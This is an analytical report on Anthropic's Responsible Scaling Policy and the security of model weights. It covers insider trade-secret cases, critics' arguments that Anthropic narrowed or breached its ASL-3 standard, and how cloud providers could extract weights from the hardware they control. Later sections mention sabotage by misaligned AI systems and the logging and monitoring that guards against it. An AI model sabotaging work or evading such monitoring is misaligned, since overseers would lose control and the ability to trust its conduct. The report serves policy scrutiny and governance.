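A separate lawsuit by xAI accused OpenAI of encouraging such thefts. Beck Reed Riden's *xAI files amended complaint against OpenAI*, a law firm's summary, lists Grok's full source code and architecture among the claimed secrets. According to Daily Journal's *xAI's lawsuit against OpenAI dismissed with leave to amend*, Judge Rita Lin wrote when dismissing the first version of the suit that Li and another employee had transferred xAI's source code to personal devices, but that nothing indicated OpenAI had told them to.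 Judges generally take a plaintiff's factual allegations as true at that stage, so her remark is not a finding that the two transferred the code.

Lin dismissed the amended suit in June 2026 without letting xAI try again, according to Reuters' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI*. She reasoned that asking a new recruit about past work is not the same as encouraging theft, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). Her reasoning concerned OpenAI's responsibility, so the decision does not show that the engineers took nothing.

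OpenAI has also claimed to be a victim, alleging in October 2026 that a former employee had taken confidential files about an unreleased AI product to Apple, according to Berg's *OpenAI Tells Court Ex-Worker Took Confidential Files To Apple* (2026). The News International's *OpenAI vs. Apple* describes the product as a device and reports Apple's response that the evidence does not support the claim. Information Age's *Apple sues OpenAI for allegedly stealing trade secrets* (2026) reported that Apple had sued OpenAI in July for allegedly stealing its hardware secrets, so each company had an interest in accusing the other.

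These cases don't show how often insiders steal. Companies may miss some thefts and may settle others privately, and nobody has published how many employees had the chance to steal and didn't. The absence of a clear theft of weights is slightly reassuring, but documents and source code are far easier to take than a multi-terabyte file, and they may be more useful to an engineer changing jobs because they explain how to build a system.

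The employees' apparent motives give some support to Anthropic's reasoning on CBRN-3. The employees seem to have wanted to advance their careers or start businesses, and none is accused of publishing what he took. If someone who stole model weights acted the same way, the weights might stay with a small group, and a jailbreak would then be the greater danger.

The same motives weaken Anthropic's case on AI R&D-4, where the main worry is theft by a competing developer. Ding's company in China proposed to build systems for training large AI models. He circulated a document there that said of Google's computing platform, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

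## Was Anthropic meeting its own standard?

Nobody outside Anthropic has shown that it broke its security standard, but two critics have given reasons to think it did. In May 2025, Greenblatt suspected that Anthropic's controls had failed the older, broader standard shortly before the company narrowed it. He may be right, but that depends on dates Anthropic has not published. In November 2025, Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued that Anthropic could not protect its models from the cloud companies that host them. His claim is stronger, because the policy's wording mostly supports it and Anthropic's staff gave differing answers.

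### What the timing suggests

Anthropic must meet the ASL-3 Security Standard once it determines that a model requires it, and this duty covers storing the model as well as releasing it. The relevant date is therefore when Anthropic made that determination, not the launch on 22 May. If it made its decision about Opus 4 in early May, for example, its controls had to satisfy version 2.1 of the policy from then on, including the promise to reduce "most insider risk".

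Greenblatt reasoned backwards from the revision. If the controls had met the old standard, he could see little reason for Anthropic to relax it just before the launch. He therefore suspected that they met only the new one, and that the company had been out of compliance for some time before 14 May. He presented this as a concern and listed several ways in which Anthropic might have stayed within its rules:

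- It may have had measures that met the old standard but were too costly to keep up for long. It could also have deleted all copies of the weights outside secure storage until the revision took effect.
- An extra security assessment may have found a weakness at the last minute, and Anthropic may have used temporary measures until it changed the policy. Greenblatt thought it would be bad to depend on such a late assessment.
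- It may have decided that Opus 4 needed ASL-3 only after 14 May, when the new standard already applied. The decision would then have come within eight days of the release. Greenblatt said it would be especially bad if Anthropic had delayed its tests until the standard was lower.

The last explanation is less suspicious than Greenblatt made it sound. Anthropic had already decided to protect its next frontier model regardless of the test results, so a late formal decision would not have delayed the launch.

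Another possible explanation is that Anthropic may have had good controls but found it hard to demonstrate that they met the standard. Before it can declare the standard met, Anthropic must write a Safeguards Report that documents its controls and argues that they are sufficient. In that report, it would have had to show that it had dealt with "most insider risk", a phrase the policy did not define.

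Version 2.1 took effect on 31 March with the old footnote intact, so whatever prompted the change probably came up in the following six weeks. One would expect Anthropic to be drafting the report then, and also to discover any weakness in its security. The timing is good evidence that the coming launch prompted the revision, but much weaker evidence of a breach.

There was a breach only if the controls failed the old standard, Anthropic had determined before 14 May that Opus 4 needed ASL-3, and it had no adequate temporary measures in place. If these three conditions are independent, someone who is 80% sure of the first and 50% sure of each of the others should put the chance of a breach at about 20%.

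### The rules for controls that are not ready

When a model needs ASL-3 security that is not ready, the policy requires Anthropic to "act promptly." It allows equally strong interim measures, with deletion of the weights as the last resort. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the interim measures and must share their plan with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

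The isolated network that Anthropic gives as an example must meet the ASL-3 standard, which is easier when the network serves a single purpose and few people need to use it. But in early May 2025 Anthropic was preparing to release Opus 4, so it probably could not have isolated every copy of the weights without disrupting that work.

Anthropic expected that deletion would rarely be necessary. Version 2.2 changed only the insider footnote, so these rules, including the pause on training equally capable models, also applied before 14 May.

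The policy does not define "promptly". If Anthropic discovered on 5 May that its controls fell short and revised the policy nine days later, it might argue that it had acted promptly, although lowering the standard does not reduce the risk in the meantime. Anthropic does not list changing the policy among its interim measures, but the policy does not forbid a change during a shortfall.

Anthropic does not seem to have replied publicly to Greenblatt's question about the timing. The answer is probably in its internal records. The Safeguards Report should describe the controls, and any interim plan should have gone to the board. The policy also requires Anthropic to notify a US government body when a model needs more than ASL-2 protection, and the date of that notice would help show which version of the standard applied. Without such records, a breach of the policy in May remains a reasonable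 suspicion.

One reader took the episode as confirmation that policies like Anthropic's are public relations, and that a company will revise them whenever they get in the way of a release. Greenblatt did not go that far. He thought Anthropic's employees took the policy seriously, and he did not expect clear and deliberate breaches of its procedures. But he expected the leadership to do what it thought best regardless, if necessary by editing the policy in ways it could defend. On this view, Anthropic's ability to fix the problem by changing the policy matters more than whether it was briefly out of compliance.

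### Habryka's argument about cloud companies

Amazon, Google and Microsoft, whose cloud platforms host Claude, also develop their own AI models. Habryka argued in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (2025) that a company's weights can be no safer than the data centres that hold them. He published the post on 18 November, the day Anthropic announced that Microsoft would host Claude. He had sent Anthropic roughly the same argument one to two months earlier, and the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman had raised the issue publicly before that.

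The argument has five steps:

1. The policy promises a high level of protection against "corporate espionage teams" and makes no exception for teams at Anthropic's partners.
2. Customers can use Claude in many of the cloud companies' regions, so its weights are probably in many of their ordinary data centres.
3. A senior executive at one of these companies could give a team almost unlimited physical access to the machines. The team could alter the access logs, for example, or send a new copy of Claude to a different machine from the one Anthropic expected.
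4. A competent team with that access could extract the weights.
5. Anthropic is therefore not highly protected against a group that it promised to protect against.

Encryption does not fully solve the problem in the fourth step. Weights can stay encrypted on a disk, but a processor has to decrypt them to run the model. Someone who controls the hardware might copy the machine's memory at that moment or tap the connection between the memory and the processor. Habryka cited a paper in which Anthropic described the measures needed to run a model without trusting the hardware's owner. Most of those measures were not standard in data centres, and he took the paper as a sign that Anthropic's own providers lacked them.

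That last inference is rather weak. A company can call for better protection than its current standard requires, and Anthropic may have been looking ahead to ASL-4. The second step also depends on indirect evidence, since Anthropic might have arranged special conditions that customers cannot see. Habryka thought this unlikely and doubted, for instance, that Anthropic had its own cameras in the data centres or access logs that the cloud company could not falsify.

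In a postscript, he wrote that he understood Microsoft's data centres to be substantially less secure than those of Amazon and Google, and he guessed that many attackers weaker than states could now access Claude's weights. He gave no technical evidence for this and wrote that he was "really not confident" of it.

Habryka was concerned about whether Anthropic's policy meant anything. If Anthropic did not keep to it, he wanted people to know, so that they would look for other ways to govern AI companies. He did not consider Anthropic's use of cloud companies especially reckless. He was even unsure whether good security at Anthropic would be good for the world, partly because the threat of theft might discourage companies from racing to build expensive models.

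### How Anthropic's staff replied

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, opened an account on the forum to answer. He wrote that Anthropic applied its ASL-3 protections in every environment where it deployed models, including the cloud, and had made no exceptions for the companies Habryka named. He agreed that an exception would have been a violation. He said he could not discuss particular partnerships.

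Both men thought that the standard applied to copies of Claude in the cloud. The policy implies this too, since it requires Anthropic to document how it meets the standard in a partner's environment. But protections that apply everywhere may not stop every attacker. Habryka asked whether Clinton was confident that a cloud provider could not extract the weights even with the support of its top executives. If so, Habryka said, Anthropic was complying with its ASL-3 commitments on this issue.

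Clinton answered briefly by email. According to Habryka, he said the 14 May revision addressed the concerns in the post, and added some comments off the record. Karnofsky took the same position in public, writing that the revision put the scenario outside the policy's scope. He treated this as separate from Clinton's point about the protections in the cloud.

The two replies are compatible. Anthropic meets the standard if its protections would stop a team with an executive's support, whether or not that team is in scope. It also meets the standard if the team is out of scope, even if the team would succeed. In public, Anthropic relied on the second defence for this scenario, so its case depended on the meaning of "insider".

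Clinton's email also gives modest support to Greenblatt's suspicion of a breach. If the May revision put cloud executives out of scope, the standard presumably covered them before, when Amazon and Google already hosted Claude. The support is only modest because Opus 4 had not yet been publicly released and Anthropic promised in version 2.1 only to reduce most insider risk.

### Is a partner's employee an insider?

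Habryka took "insiders" to mean people who work at Anthropic, and at most its contractors too. Karnofsky included people at partner companies. He cited a definition from the US government's cybersecurity agency, and argued that it makes sense to group everyone with authorised access because they are hard to defend against for similar reasons, wherever they work.

Karnofsky also checked how the RAND report on securing model weights uses the word. One sentence gives company employees as an *example* of insider threats, which suggests there are others. But he acknowledged that almost everywhere else the report mentions only employees.

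Habryka replied that he had asked between 5 and 15 people, many with some background in cybersecurity, and was confident that Karnofsky's reading was unusual. He also cited answers from Claude and Gemini that agreed with him. Neither is strong evidence, since he chose the people himself and a language model's answer can depend on how the user asks the question.

The text of the policy is better evidence, and it mostly supports Habryka. The footnote that excludes sophisticated insiders is attached to the words "internal employees". In the changelog, Anthropic justified the exclusion by the small number of "employees" who might be capable of theft, and did not mention partners. The policy also covers partners' environments separately. However, the footnote's definitions refer to "an insider" and never expressly limit the term to Anthropic's staff.

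The disagreement shifted when Karnofsky explained that he had taken a *sophisticated* insider to mean someone with authorised access to the weights themselves. The policy refers instead to access to "systems that process model weights", and he wrote that he was not sure why, even after asking around. The difference is large in a data centre, where a technician may service a machine every day without permission to read what is on it.

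The three readings classify people at a cloud company differently:

| Person at the cloud company | Insiders are Anthropic's own staff | Insiders include partners' staff; access to systems counts | Insiders include partners' staff; only authorised access to weights counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technician who services the machines but may not read the weights | Covered | Excluded | Covered |
| Engineer with authorised access to the weights | Covered | Excluded | Excluded |
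| Executive without authorised access who orders a theft | Covered | Excluded if able to get access to the machines | Covered |

Only the middle reading clearly puts Habryka's scenario out of scope, and Karnofsky did not hold that reading. He read the standard as covering an executive who orders a theft, unless that executive has authorised access to the weights. He later wrote that he considered partners' employees with physical but not authorised access to be in scope. He had the impression that Anthropic was highly protected against them too, although he did not know all the details and the decision was not his.

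Habryka was surprised that anyone at a cloud company might have authorised access. He wondered whether this included the heads of Microsoft and Google's AI division, who would then be insiders at Anthropic while running competing AI efforts. Karnofsky did not say who had such access. He clarified that a theft by someone outside the ASL-3 standard's scope would still be a security incident for Anthropic, even if the standard did not require the company to prevent it.

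The readings also differ in how many people they exclude. Habryka estimated that the broad reading excluded 2,000 to 3,000 people, whereas he and others had expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access and thought that more people met the definition inside Anthropic than outside it, but neither he nor Habryka gave a count.

Karnofsky relied on the insider revision, but another part of the policy might have given Anthropic a better defence. The standard also excludes about ten non-state groups that have state-level resources and are *capable* of building novel attacks from previously unknown flaws. Habryka argued that this did not apply, because the theft would need no such attack. But the exclusion depends on what a group can do, whatever method it uses, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft might well qualify. Habryka's stronger objection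 is that if these three companies count, many more than ten organisations probably do.

Karnofsky said he would argue for clearer wording, or a revision, in the next version of the policy. He had also come to think that so much detail was unlikely to be a good idea, since it is hard to know in advance which measures will matter most. Habryka suggested three remedies, starting with the one he preferred:

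- Add an explicit exception for major cloud companies.
- Use a word other than "insider" for the people Anthropic means to exclude.
- At the very least, define "insider".

All three would make the promise more accurate without making the weights safer. Habryka accepted that Anthropic might reasonably choose not to defend against large American competitors, but he wanted Anthropic to state this in the policy.

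### Could a cloud company take the weights?

Once Karnofsky had put unauthorised staff back in scope, the dispute was about whether they could extract the weights. He guessed that this would be quite difficult for people who could log in to the same machines, but he was not confident.

Another participant gave a more detailed defence, arguing that physical access to a server does not necessarily let someone read its data. They used Amazon as an example of a well-run cloud company. Amazon designed its Nitro hardware so that no employee, however senior, can read customers' data. Special chips check that nobody has tampered with the machine, and no administrator account can override the restrictions. The security firm NCC Group reviewed the system and found no gaps that would undermine these claims.

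Habryka answered that people with unrestricted access to hardware have a long record of breaking into it. He believed a moderately skilled team could extract the weights from a typical machine while it was running Claude.

The two sides were partly talking about different attackers. Amazon's design is good evidence that a dishonest technician couldn't steal the weights, because the technician would have to get around restrictions that colleagues maintain. It is weaker evidence that Amazon itself couldn't, because the company controls the hardware and procedures that enforce those restrictions. An executive who wanted the weights might be able to order engineers to change the restrictions, though the engineers would have to cooperate and any of them could report it.

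A participant in an earlier discussion fairly objected that Habryka had not met the burden of proof, because he had not analysed why cloud companies' many overlapping safeguards would fail. These include protected areas of the processor that decrypt data only for approved software, and separate devices that guard the keys. Some of these companies also run computing services for the US government's classified work. Habryka offered to bet at two to one that an independent expert would agree with him, but he did not describe a complete attack on the systems that run Claude, and probably could not have done so without knowing how Anthropic had set them up.

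They also disagreed about whether any executive would attempt a theft. Karnofsky doubted that these companies had teams for stealing from partners, or that their executives would approve of it at AI's current level. Habryka thought there was about a 50% chance that at least one of the three had a team capable of the theft, and about a 6% chance that any of them would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year. An opponent on X objected that stealing the weights would be a serious crime and would permanently damage Microsoft. Habryka compared it to the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which a large company committed fraud despite the risk of being caught.

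He also gave a calculation with invented numbers. Suppose that 30% of Microsoft's share price depends on having the best model, and that stealing Claude would make Microsoft 10 percentage points more likely to have it. The expected gain is 3% of the company's value. If the chance of being caught is 10%, the theft pays off unless getting caught would cost more than 30% of that value. The calculation leaves out the prospect of prison, which might matter more to an executive than the share price.

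A low chance of an attempt reduces the danger, but it does not show that Anthropic kept its promise. The standard measures how well Anthropic can resist certain attackers, and it lists corporate espionage teams regardless of how likely they are to attack. Anthropic promised protection only against "most attackers' attempts", and three cloud companies are a small share of all possible corporate spies. Leaving them out would still be a poor reading of the promise, because companies that build AI models have more use for Claude's weights than almost any other business.

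Habryka was therefore probably right that the standard, as written, covered a theft ordered by an executive at a cloud company. His view that such a theft would have succeeded is plausible, because defending a machine against its owner is very hard, but it remains uncertain. The evidence that could confirm or refute it is in Anthropic's agreements and technical arrangements with its partners.

### The people who decide

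The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer judge whether Anthropic has met its standard and also propose changes to it. The officer reviews major contracts, including partnerships to deploy models, and so should have checked whether the agreement with Microsoft was consistent with the policy.

The board must consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust before approving a change, but the Trust cannot veto the change under this procedure. Anthropic must publish each new version before it takes effect, so readers can see that the standard has changed. The policy does not require the company to disclose whether it was meeting the old standard at the time.

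The board's approval gives some protection against a convenient revision. In May 2025, the directors could have asked whether Anthropic's controls met the existing footnote, and refused to change it until the controls did. Anthropic has not published what the directors asked or what the Trust advised. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (Anthropic, 2026) keeps the same procedure, except that the company may now publish a change on the day it takes effect.

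### Outside reviews and reports from staff

Anthropic has admitted to breaches of its policy before. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and described four shortfalls:

- It finished one round of evaluations three days late.
- It replaced some test tasks without updating the policy, which an ambiguous passage might have required.
- Some of its tests left out basic ways of getting better answers from a model.
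- Its tests in one area were not designed to provide the required safety margin.

Anthropic judged that all four shortfalls posed minimal risk, and concluded that it needed a more flexible policy and better tracking of its own compliance. It deserves credit for the admission, but all four shortfalls concerned the testing of models rather than the security of the weights, where admitting a weakness could help an attacker.

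In version 2.2, Anthropic also promised a review by an outside party about once a year. The reviewer would check whether Anthropic had followed its main procedures, without judging whether the results were good. Such a review could largely settle the question about May 2025 by establishing when the company decided that Opus 4 needed ASL-3 and whether anyone approved interim measures. It would do less to settle Habryka's claim, because a reviewer could confirm that Anthropic had documented how it met the standard at Microsoft without testing whether Microsoft could take the weights.

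Anthropic promised to commission these reviews but not to publish them. Its public log of policy updates, as of 26 May 2026, lists no outside review of procedure for 2025 and no account of shortfalls like the one from 2024. The company may have commissioned a review and kept it private. In version 3.4 of the policy, from July 2026, Anthropic still commits to an annual review but not to publishing it.

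Employees are another possible check, because some know how the controls work and they can report suspected breaches anonymously. Under version 2.2, reports about the Responsible Scaling Officer's conduct could go to the board, and Anthropic committed to investigating reports and protecting those who made them. It published its detailed rules for such reports in December 2025, as noted in *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) by AIWI, an organisation that supports whistleblowers at AI companies.

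Anthropic revised these rules in February 2026, adding more ways to report and letting employees ask informally whether something might be a violation. An engineer who was unsure whether a partner's technician counted as an insider could ask this way. Under the current policy, at least one of the executives who receive reports must not answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and the board receives quarterly updates.

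The public may learn less from these reports than before. In version 2.2, Anthropic promised to release information periodically about internal reports of possible breaches. Version 3.4 says only that Anthropic "may provide public notice" of a confirmed breach that involves a material safety risk. But Anthropic must now disclose in its regular Risk Reports any noteworthy case in which its safeguards differed, even temporarily, from its earlier descriptions. If that rule had existed in May 2025, Anthropic might have had to explain a temporary gap in its controls.

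The current policy also provides for outside experts to review the Risk Reports. They must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and they see nearly everything that the public version leaves out. Unlike the procedural reviewer, they can judge whether the company's reasoning is sound, and Anthropic must ask them to publish their findings. But a full review is required only if the Trust requests one, or if a report both has important redactions and covers a model that has crossed the policy's threshold for automated AI research. For less capable models, outside experts would therefore judge security at the cloud companies only if the Trust asked for a review or Anthropic volunteered one.

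## Has tying security to a model's capabilities worked in practice?

The approach worked once, for ASL-3. Anthropic had stronger security in place on the day it released Claude Opus 4, although it had narrowed the standard eight days earlier. Its published policies since then contain no security standard above ASL-3. In November 2026, it determined that it had met a threshold much like the one that used to require protection against theft by states, but it had dropped that requirement nine months earlier.

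### What the trigger achieved

Version 2 of the Responsible Scaling Policy gave Anthropic a stronger reason not to delay security work than an open-ended promise to improve would have, because a shortfall in ASL-3 security could hold up its next model. The policy also set an earlier target. In version 2.2, Anthropic aimed to be close to meeting the ASL-3 Security Standard by the time a model could do a set of two-to-eight-hour software tasks, which the company used as a test for ruling out AI R&D-4. Models should reach that point well before they can replace a junior researcher.

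The dates fit this account. Anthropic published its plans for ASL-3 security in October 2024 and activated the standard about seven months later. Three of the four controls it highlighted at launch were in those plans. But Anthropic also wrote in October 2024 that many of the planned measures were already in place, so the trigger can't explain all of them. A company with valuable weights would also have protected them to some extent under any policy.

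In February 2026, Anthropic reviewed the policy's record in the post that introduced version 3.0. It concluded that the policy had worked as an internal "forcing function", as it had hoped, by making safeguards a condition of launching a model. As an example, it cited the classifiers that block content about biological and chemical weapons, which it had developed to comply with the ASL-3 Deployment Standard. It also found that the ASL-3 standard as a whole had proved feasible at a reasonable cost.

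This is decent evidence for the half of ASL-3 that deals with misuse. The review's only finding on theft is the general one that the standard was feasible. Anthropic did not mention in the review that it had narrowed the security standard's coverage of insiders shortly before the launch.

Anthropic also counted others' imitation of its policy as a success. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of its first policy, and some companies have since built classifiers against biological weapons. California, New York and the EU have started to require leading AI developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks. But none of Anthropic's examples concerns theft by employees. Another developer can adopt the rule that dangerous capabilities call for stronger safeguards and still decide for itself which attackers to guard against.

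### Ambiguous thresholds

Anthropic was less satisfied with the Capability Thresholds. It had expected them to mark important moments for the whole industry. When a model crossed one, the company would add its own safeguards and use the evidence to persuade governments and competitors to act. In practice, models came close to the thresholds and Anthropic could not tell whether they had crossed them because, it wrote, the science of testing was not developed enough.

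Anthropic's main example was biology. Claude models now pass most of the tests that the company can run quickly, so it can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low, but passing doesn't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a large trial in a working laboratory to get better evidence, but the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

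Under the policy, a model moves up a level if Anthropic cannot rule out the danger, and the company applied this rule to Opus 4. The rule is easy to accept when the next level is affordable and nearly ready, as ASL-3 was. But if the next level would be extremely expensive, or nobody knows how to build it, uncertainty about the danger gives the company a strong reason to change the rule. Anthropic acknowledged that this uncertainty also makes other companies and governments harder to persuade.

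The same difficulty soon arose with AI research. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross AI R&D-4, the threshold at which a model can do the whole job of a junior researcher. It added that ruling this out was increasingly difficult and depended on assessments "more subjective than we would like". When it launched Opus 4.5, Anthropic had promised a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than that one. It published the report on Opus 4.6 with the announcement.

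This precaution required little of Anthropic. A model at AI R&D-4 needed ASL-3 security and a written case about misaligned goals. Anthropic had maintained that level of security since May 2025, and the sabotage report resembled such a case. The decision on Opus 4.6 therefore did not test whether Anthropic would introduce a much more demanding level of security on time.

Version 3.0 took effect two weeks later. Version 3.4 no longer includes the AI R&D-4 threshold. A new category covers AI systems with enough access and autonomy to sabotage important work, the danger Anthropic had emphasised at AI R&D-4. The remaining threshold for AI research is far higher, and Anthropic concedes that it might be sensible to add earlier thresholds with less demanding safeguards.

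### The promise to define ASL-4

Some critics think Anthropic relaxes its promises just before it has to keep them. The insider revision is one example. Garrison Lovely, the journalist who writes Obsolete, gave another on the day Anthropic released Opus 4.

Anthropic committed in its 2023 policy to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3". This kind of promise is useful because a company can set strict requirements more freely before it has finished a model that must meet them. But when Anthropic first activated ASL-3 in May 2025, its policy still did not specify what ASL-4 security would require. The company wrote only that it planned to add more information later.

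A spokesperson told Obsolete that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 revision, which had changed how the levels worked. After the article appeared, Anthropic added that its policy did define the capability thresholds for ASL-4. Lovely replied that the original promise also covered "warning sign evaluations", tests that show when a model is getting close to a threshold. Anthropic was to define these evaluations before training any ASL-3 model.

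Lovely was right about the difference, and the spokesperson's answer was incomplete. Anthropic dropped the promise in version 2.1 of its policy, which took effect on 31 March 2025, 52 days before the launch, and recorded the decision in the policy's changelog. It reasoned that capability thresholds do not fall naturally into levels, so preparing each level's tests in advance would add unnecessary complexity. Instead, it promised to reconsider the whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

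That is a reasonable argument about tests, since models may become dangerous in biology and in AI research at quite different times. But it does not explain why ASL-4 security remained undefined, because Anthropic already expected to need it at both CBRN-4 and AI R&D-5. Under version 2.2, the company did not have to describe the safeguards for a threshold until it was about to train or deploy a model that reached that threshold.

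The promise was no longer in force on 22 May, so Anthropic did not break its policy by releasing Opus 4 without defining ASL-4. A reader of the article suggested another defence, that Anthropic might not technically have reached ASL-3 because it had not determined that Opus 4 needed the protections. This may be correct on a literal reading. But the 2023 promise was meant to make Anthropic prepare early, and early preparation is more useful when it is unclear whether a model has crossed a threshold.

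Lovely also objected that Anthropic had removed the promise quietly. The main version history did not mention the removal, which appeared only in a longer document linked from that page. He asked what a commitment means if a company can withdraw it without public scrutiny. The spokesperson disagreed that Anthropic could update the policy at any time, citing the roles of the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Lovely doubted that the Trust was a strong check. TIME had reported that the Trust would appoint three of five directors by November 2024, but Anthropic's website still listed only four directors.

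### Revisions close to a threshold

Two later revisions also came shortly before or after important decisions about a threshold.

| Effective date | Change | Related event |
|---|---|---|
| 31 March 2025 | Drops the promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Anthropic activates ASL-3 52 days later |
| 14 May 2025 | Excludes insiders with access to systems that process weights | Anthropic activates ASL-3 eight days later |
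| 24 February 2026 | Drops the requirement for ASL-4 security at higher thresholds | Two weeks earlier, Anthropic says AI R&D-4 is becoming hard to rule out |
| 8 July 2026 | Specifies that AI research tools do not trigger the threshold if overall progress is not speeding up | Anthropic determines about four months later that it has met the threshold |

There is an innocent explanation for some of this. A company learns most about a requirement when it tries to apply it, so it will discover many of the requirement's faults just before reaching a threshold. Anthropic also had a real argument for the July change. If AI tools speed up research while other factors slow it by the same amount, overall progress may continue at its old rate.

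Some revisions made the policy stricter. Version 2.1 added the CBRN-4 threshold, and version 3.2 let the Trust request outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. But all four changes in the table either reduced what Anthropic had to do or made a threshold harder to reach. If the company were only correcting mistakes, more of the corrections made close to a threshold would probably have increased its obligations.

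Version 3.4 partly addresses this problem. In it, Anthropic promises to try not to lower its safety goals simply because it cannot achieve them, which is close to what Greenblatt suspected it of doing in May 2025. However, the promise applies to the nonbinding goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, not to changes in the policy itself.

### The clause on rivals

Version 2.2 of the Responsible Scaling Policy let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival crossed a threshold without equivalent protections, but the company did not rely on this clause to exclude the insiders. In its changelog, Anthropic instead claimed that they added little risk.

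The idea behind the clause later became central to the policy. In version 3.4, Anthropic says its old policy committed it to keep the risk from its own models acceptable regardless of what competitors did. It now worries that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this has not happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for. It therefore separates what it plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry.

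The new policy also adds some checks on this kind of argument. If Anthropic decides that AI is imposing a high risk across the industry, but goes ahead partly because its own systems add relatively little to that risk, it must publish an analysis comparing its models and protections with those of competitors. It must also describe what it has done to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, both the board and the Trust must approve the report, whereas the insider revision needed only the board's approval.

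### What version 3 requires for security

Version 3.4 of the policy, effective from 8 July 2026, appears to be the latest. Anthropic still uses the term ASL-3 for its current protections but no longer defines levels for future models. The table shows what it now plans and recommends to protect model weights and guard against insiders.

| Threshold or danger | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
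|---|---|---|
| Help for people with basic technical training to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve on ASL-3 protections | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
| Replacing the scarce experts needed to develop novel weapons of this kind | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, covering more uses | Security roughly at RAND's SL4, depending on the likely attackers |
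| Sabotage by misaligned AI systems | Report on capabilities, monitoring and risk | Restrict and monitor what AI systems can do inside the company |
| Automation or dramatic acceleration of AI research | Ambitious security research, and central logs of all critical development work | Security roughly at SL4, plus controls on insiders with the highest access |

Anthropic's recommendation to other developers on known weapons is surprisingly modest. Anthropic activated ASL-3 because of the danger from these weapons, but the recommendation resembles the old aim of ASL-2, which Karnofsky had considered roughly sufficient for models that pose this danger. Anthropic's plan for itself is stronger, because the company promises to keep its measures at least as robust as ASL-3.

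That promise is harder to check than the old standard. Version 3.4 doesn't list the attackers that Anthropic must keep out, so outsiders can only ask whether the protections as a whole have become weaker, which is hard to judge when many details are secret.

#### Insiders and partners

Anthropic removed the footnote on insiders along with the list of attackers. Version 3.4 does not distinguish between basic and sophisticated insiders, so it neither restores the broader protection of version 2.1 nor keeps the formal exclusion. Whether an engineer can copy the weights still matters for safety, but it no longer determines whether Anthropic meets a published standard.

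Anthropic plans to watch its staff more closely. It wants to collect logs of all critical AI development activities and use AI to search them for security threats, including worrying behaviour by insiders, a term it uses here for both people and AI systems. Its August 2026 Risk Report similarly lists model weight security among the "blocking interventions" against misbehaviour by its own models.

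The recommendations for automated AI research go much further. A developer should be able to argue that even malicious insiders with the greatest possible access could not use its models to cause a catastrophe. This would probably require strong controls or monitoring for all employees and contractors, including the chief executive. Anthropic does not commit to meeting this recommendation unilaterally.

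Anthropic has also restricted some information within the company. Before version 3.4, all staff with regular clearance were to receive the full Risk Reports. Anthropic now promises full versions to at least 200 employees and versions with few redactions to the rest, because some information is too sensitive to share widely as the company grows. This reduces the damage a disloyal employee could do, but fewer people can now compare the full report with what they know about the controls.

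Version 3.4 no longer requires Anthropic to document how its models meet the standard in a partner's environment, though the Responsible Scaling Officer must still check major contracts against the policy. It also removes the passage that Karnofsky and Habryka disagreed about, and does not specify how to treat a cloud company's staff.

Anthropic's recommendation for automated AI research does bear on their disagreement. It would have companies defend against the strongest plausible attackers outside a credible industry-wide safety regime, so companies inside the regime would not have to treat one another as threats to their weights. If Amazon, Google and Microsoft belonged to such a regime, the recommendation would amount to the exception for cloud companies that Habryka preferred. It would give Anthropic no reason to ignore those companies as threats before such a regime exists.

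#### When Anthropic must pause

Under version 2.2, Anthropic's duty to pause training did not depend on what its competitors did. The commitments to delay in version 3.4 do. They also apply only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as those that cross the threshold for automated AI research. It must delay in two situations:

- Anthropic has such a model or will have one very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one. It must then be able to argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay as long as necessary, unless it stops believing that it has a significant lead.
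- Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with such models, or about to have them, can make that strong argument themselves. It must then delay until its overall protection is at least as good as theirs.

Neither commitment applies when several companies are close together and at least one has poor safeguards, or when Anthropic cannot tell how good a rival's safeguards are. Both situations seem likely in a competitive industry. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, and it clarified in version 3.1 that it is always free to pause.

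A third commitment could improve security without a pause. If a competitor reduces an important risk much better than Anthropic does, and Anthropic could take the same measure at a similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match the competitor. A competitor that found an inexpensive way to stop its own engineers from copying weights could put some pressure on Anthropic to follow.

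#### Public goals with dates

The Frontier Safety Roadmap ties its goals to target dates rather than to a model's capabilities. Anthropic has met some of them. By 2 April 2026, it had launched its planned "moonshot" research projects, which explore unconventional ways to protect against the best-resourced attackers. It replaced the launch goal with more detailed goals for the projects.

Anthropic completed another goal on 6 October, almost three months early, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026). The goal was to build an internal method that found jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its reward programme combined. The company compared its automated system with the programmes it had run on its biological weapons classifiers between April and September. It had been only moderately confident of success when it set the goal in February.

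These results suggest that a public deadline can motivate a company even when no capability threshold applies. But launching a research project is much easier than achieving the security it is meant to make possible, and better jailbreak testing does not protect against someone who takes the weights. Anthropic can also change its goals, although it must record the change.

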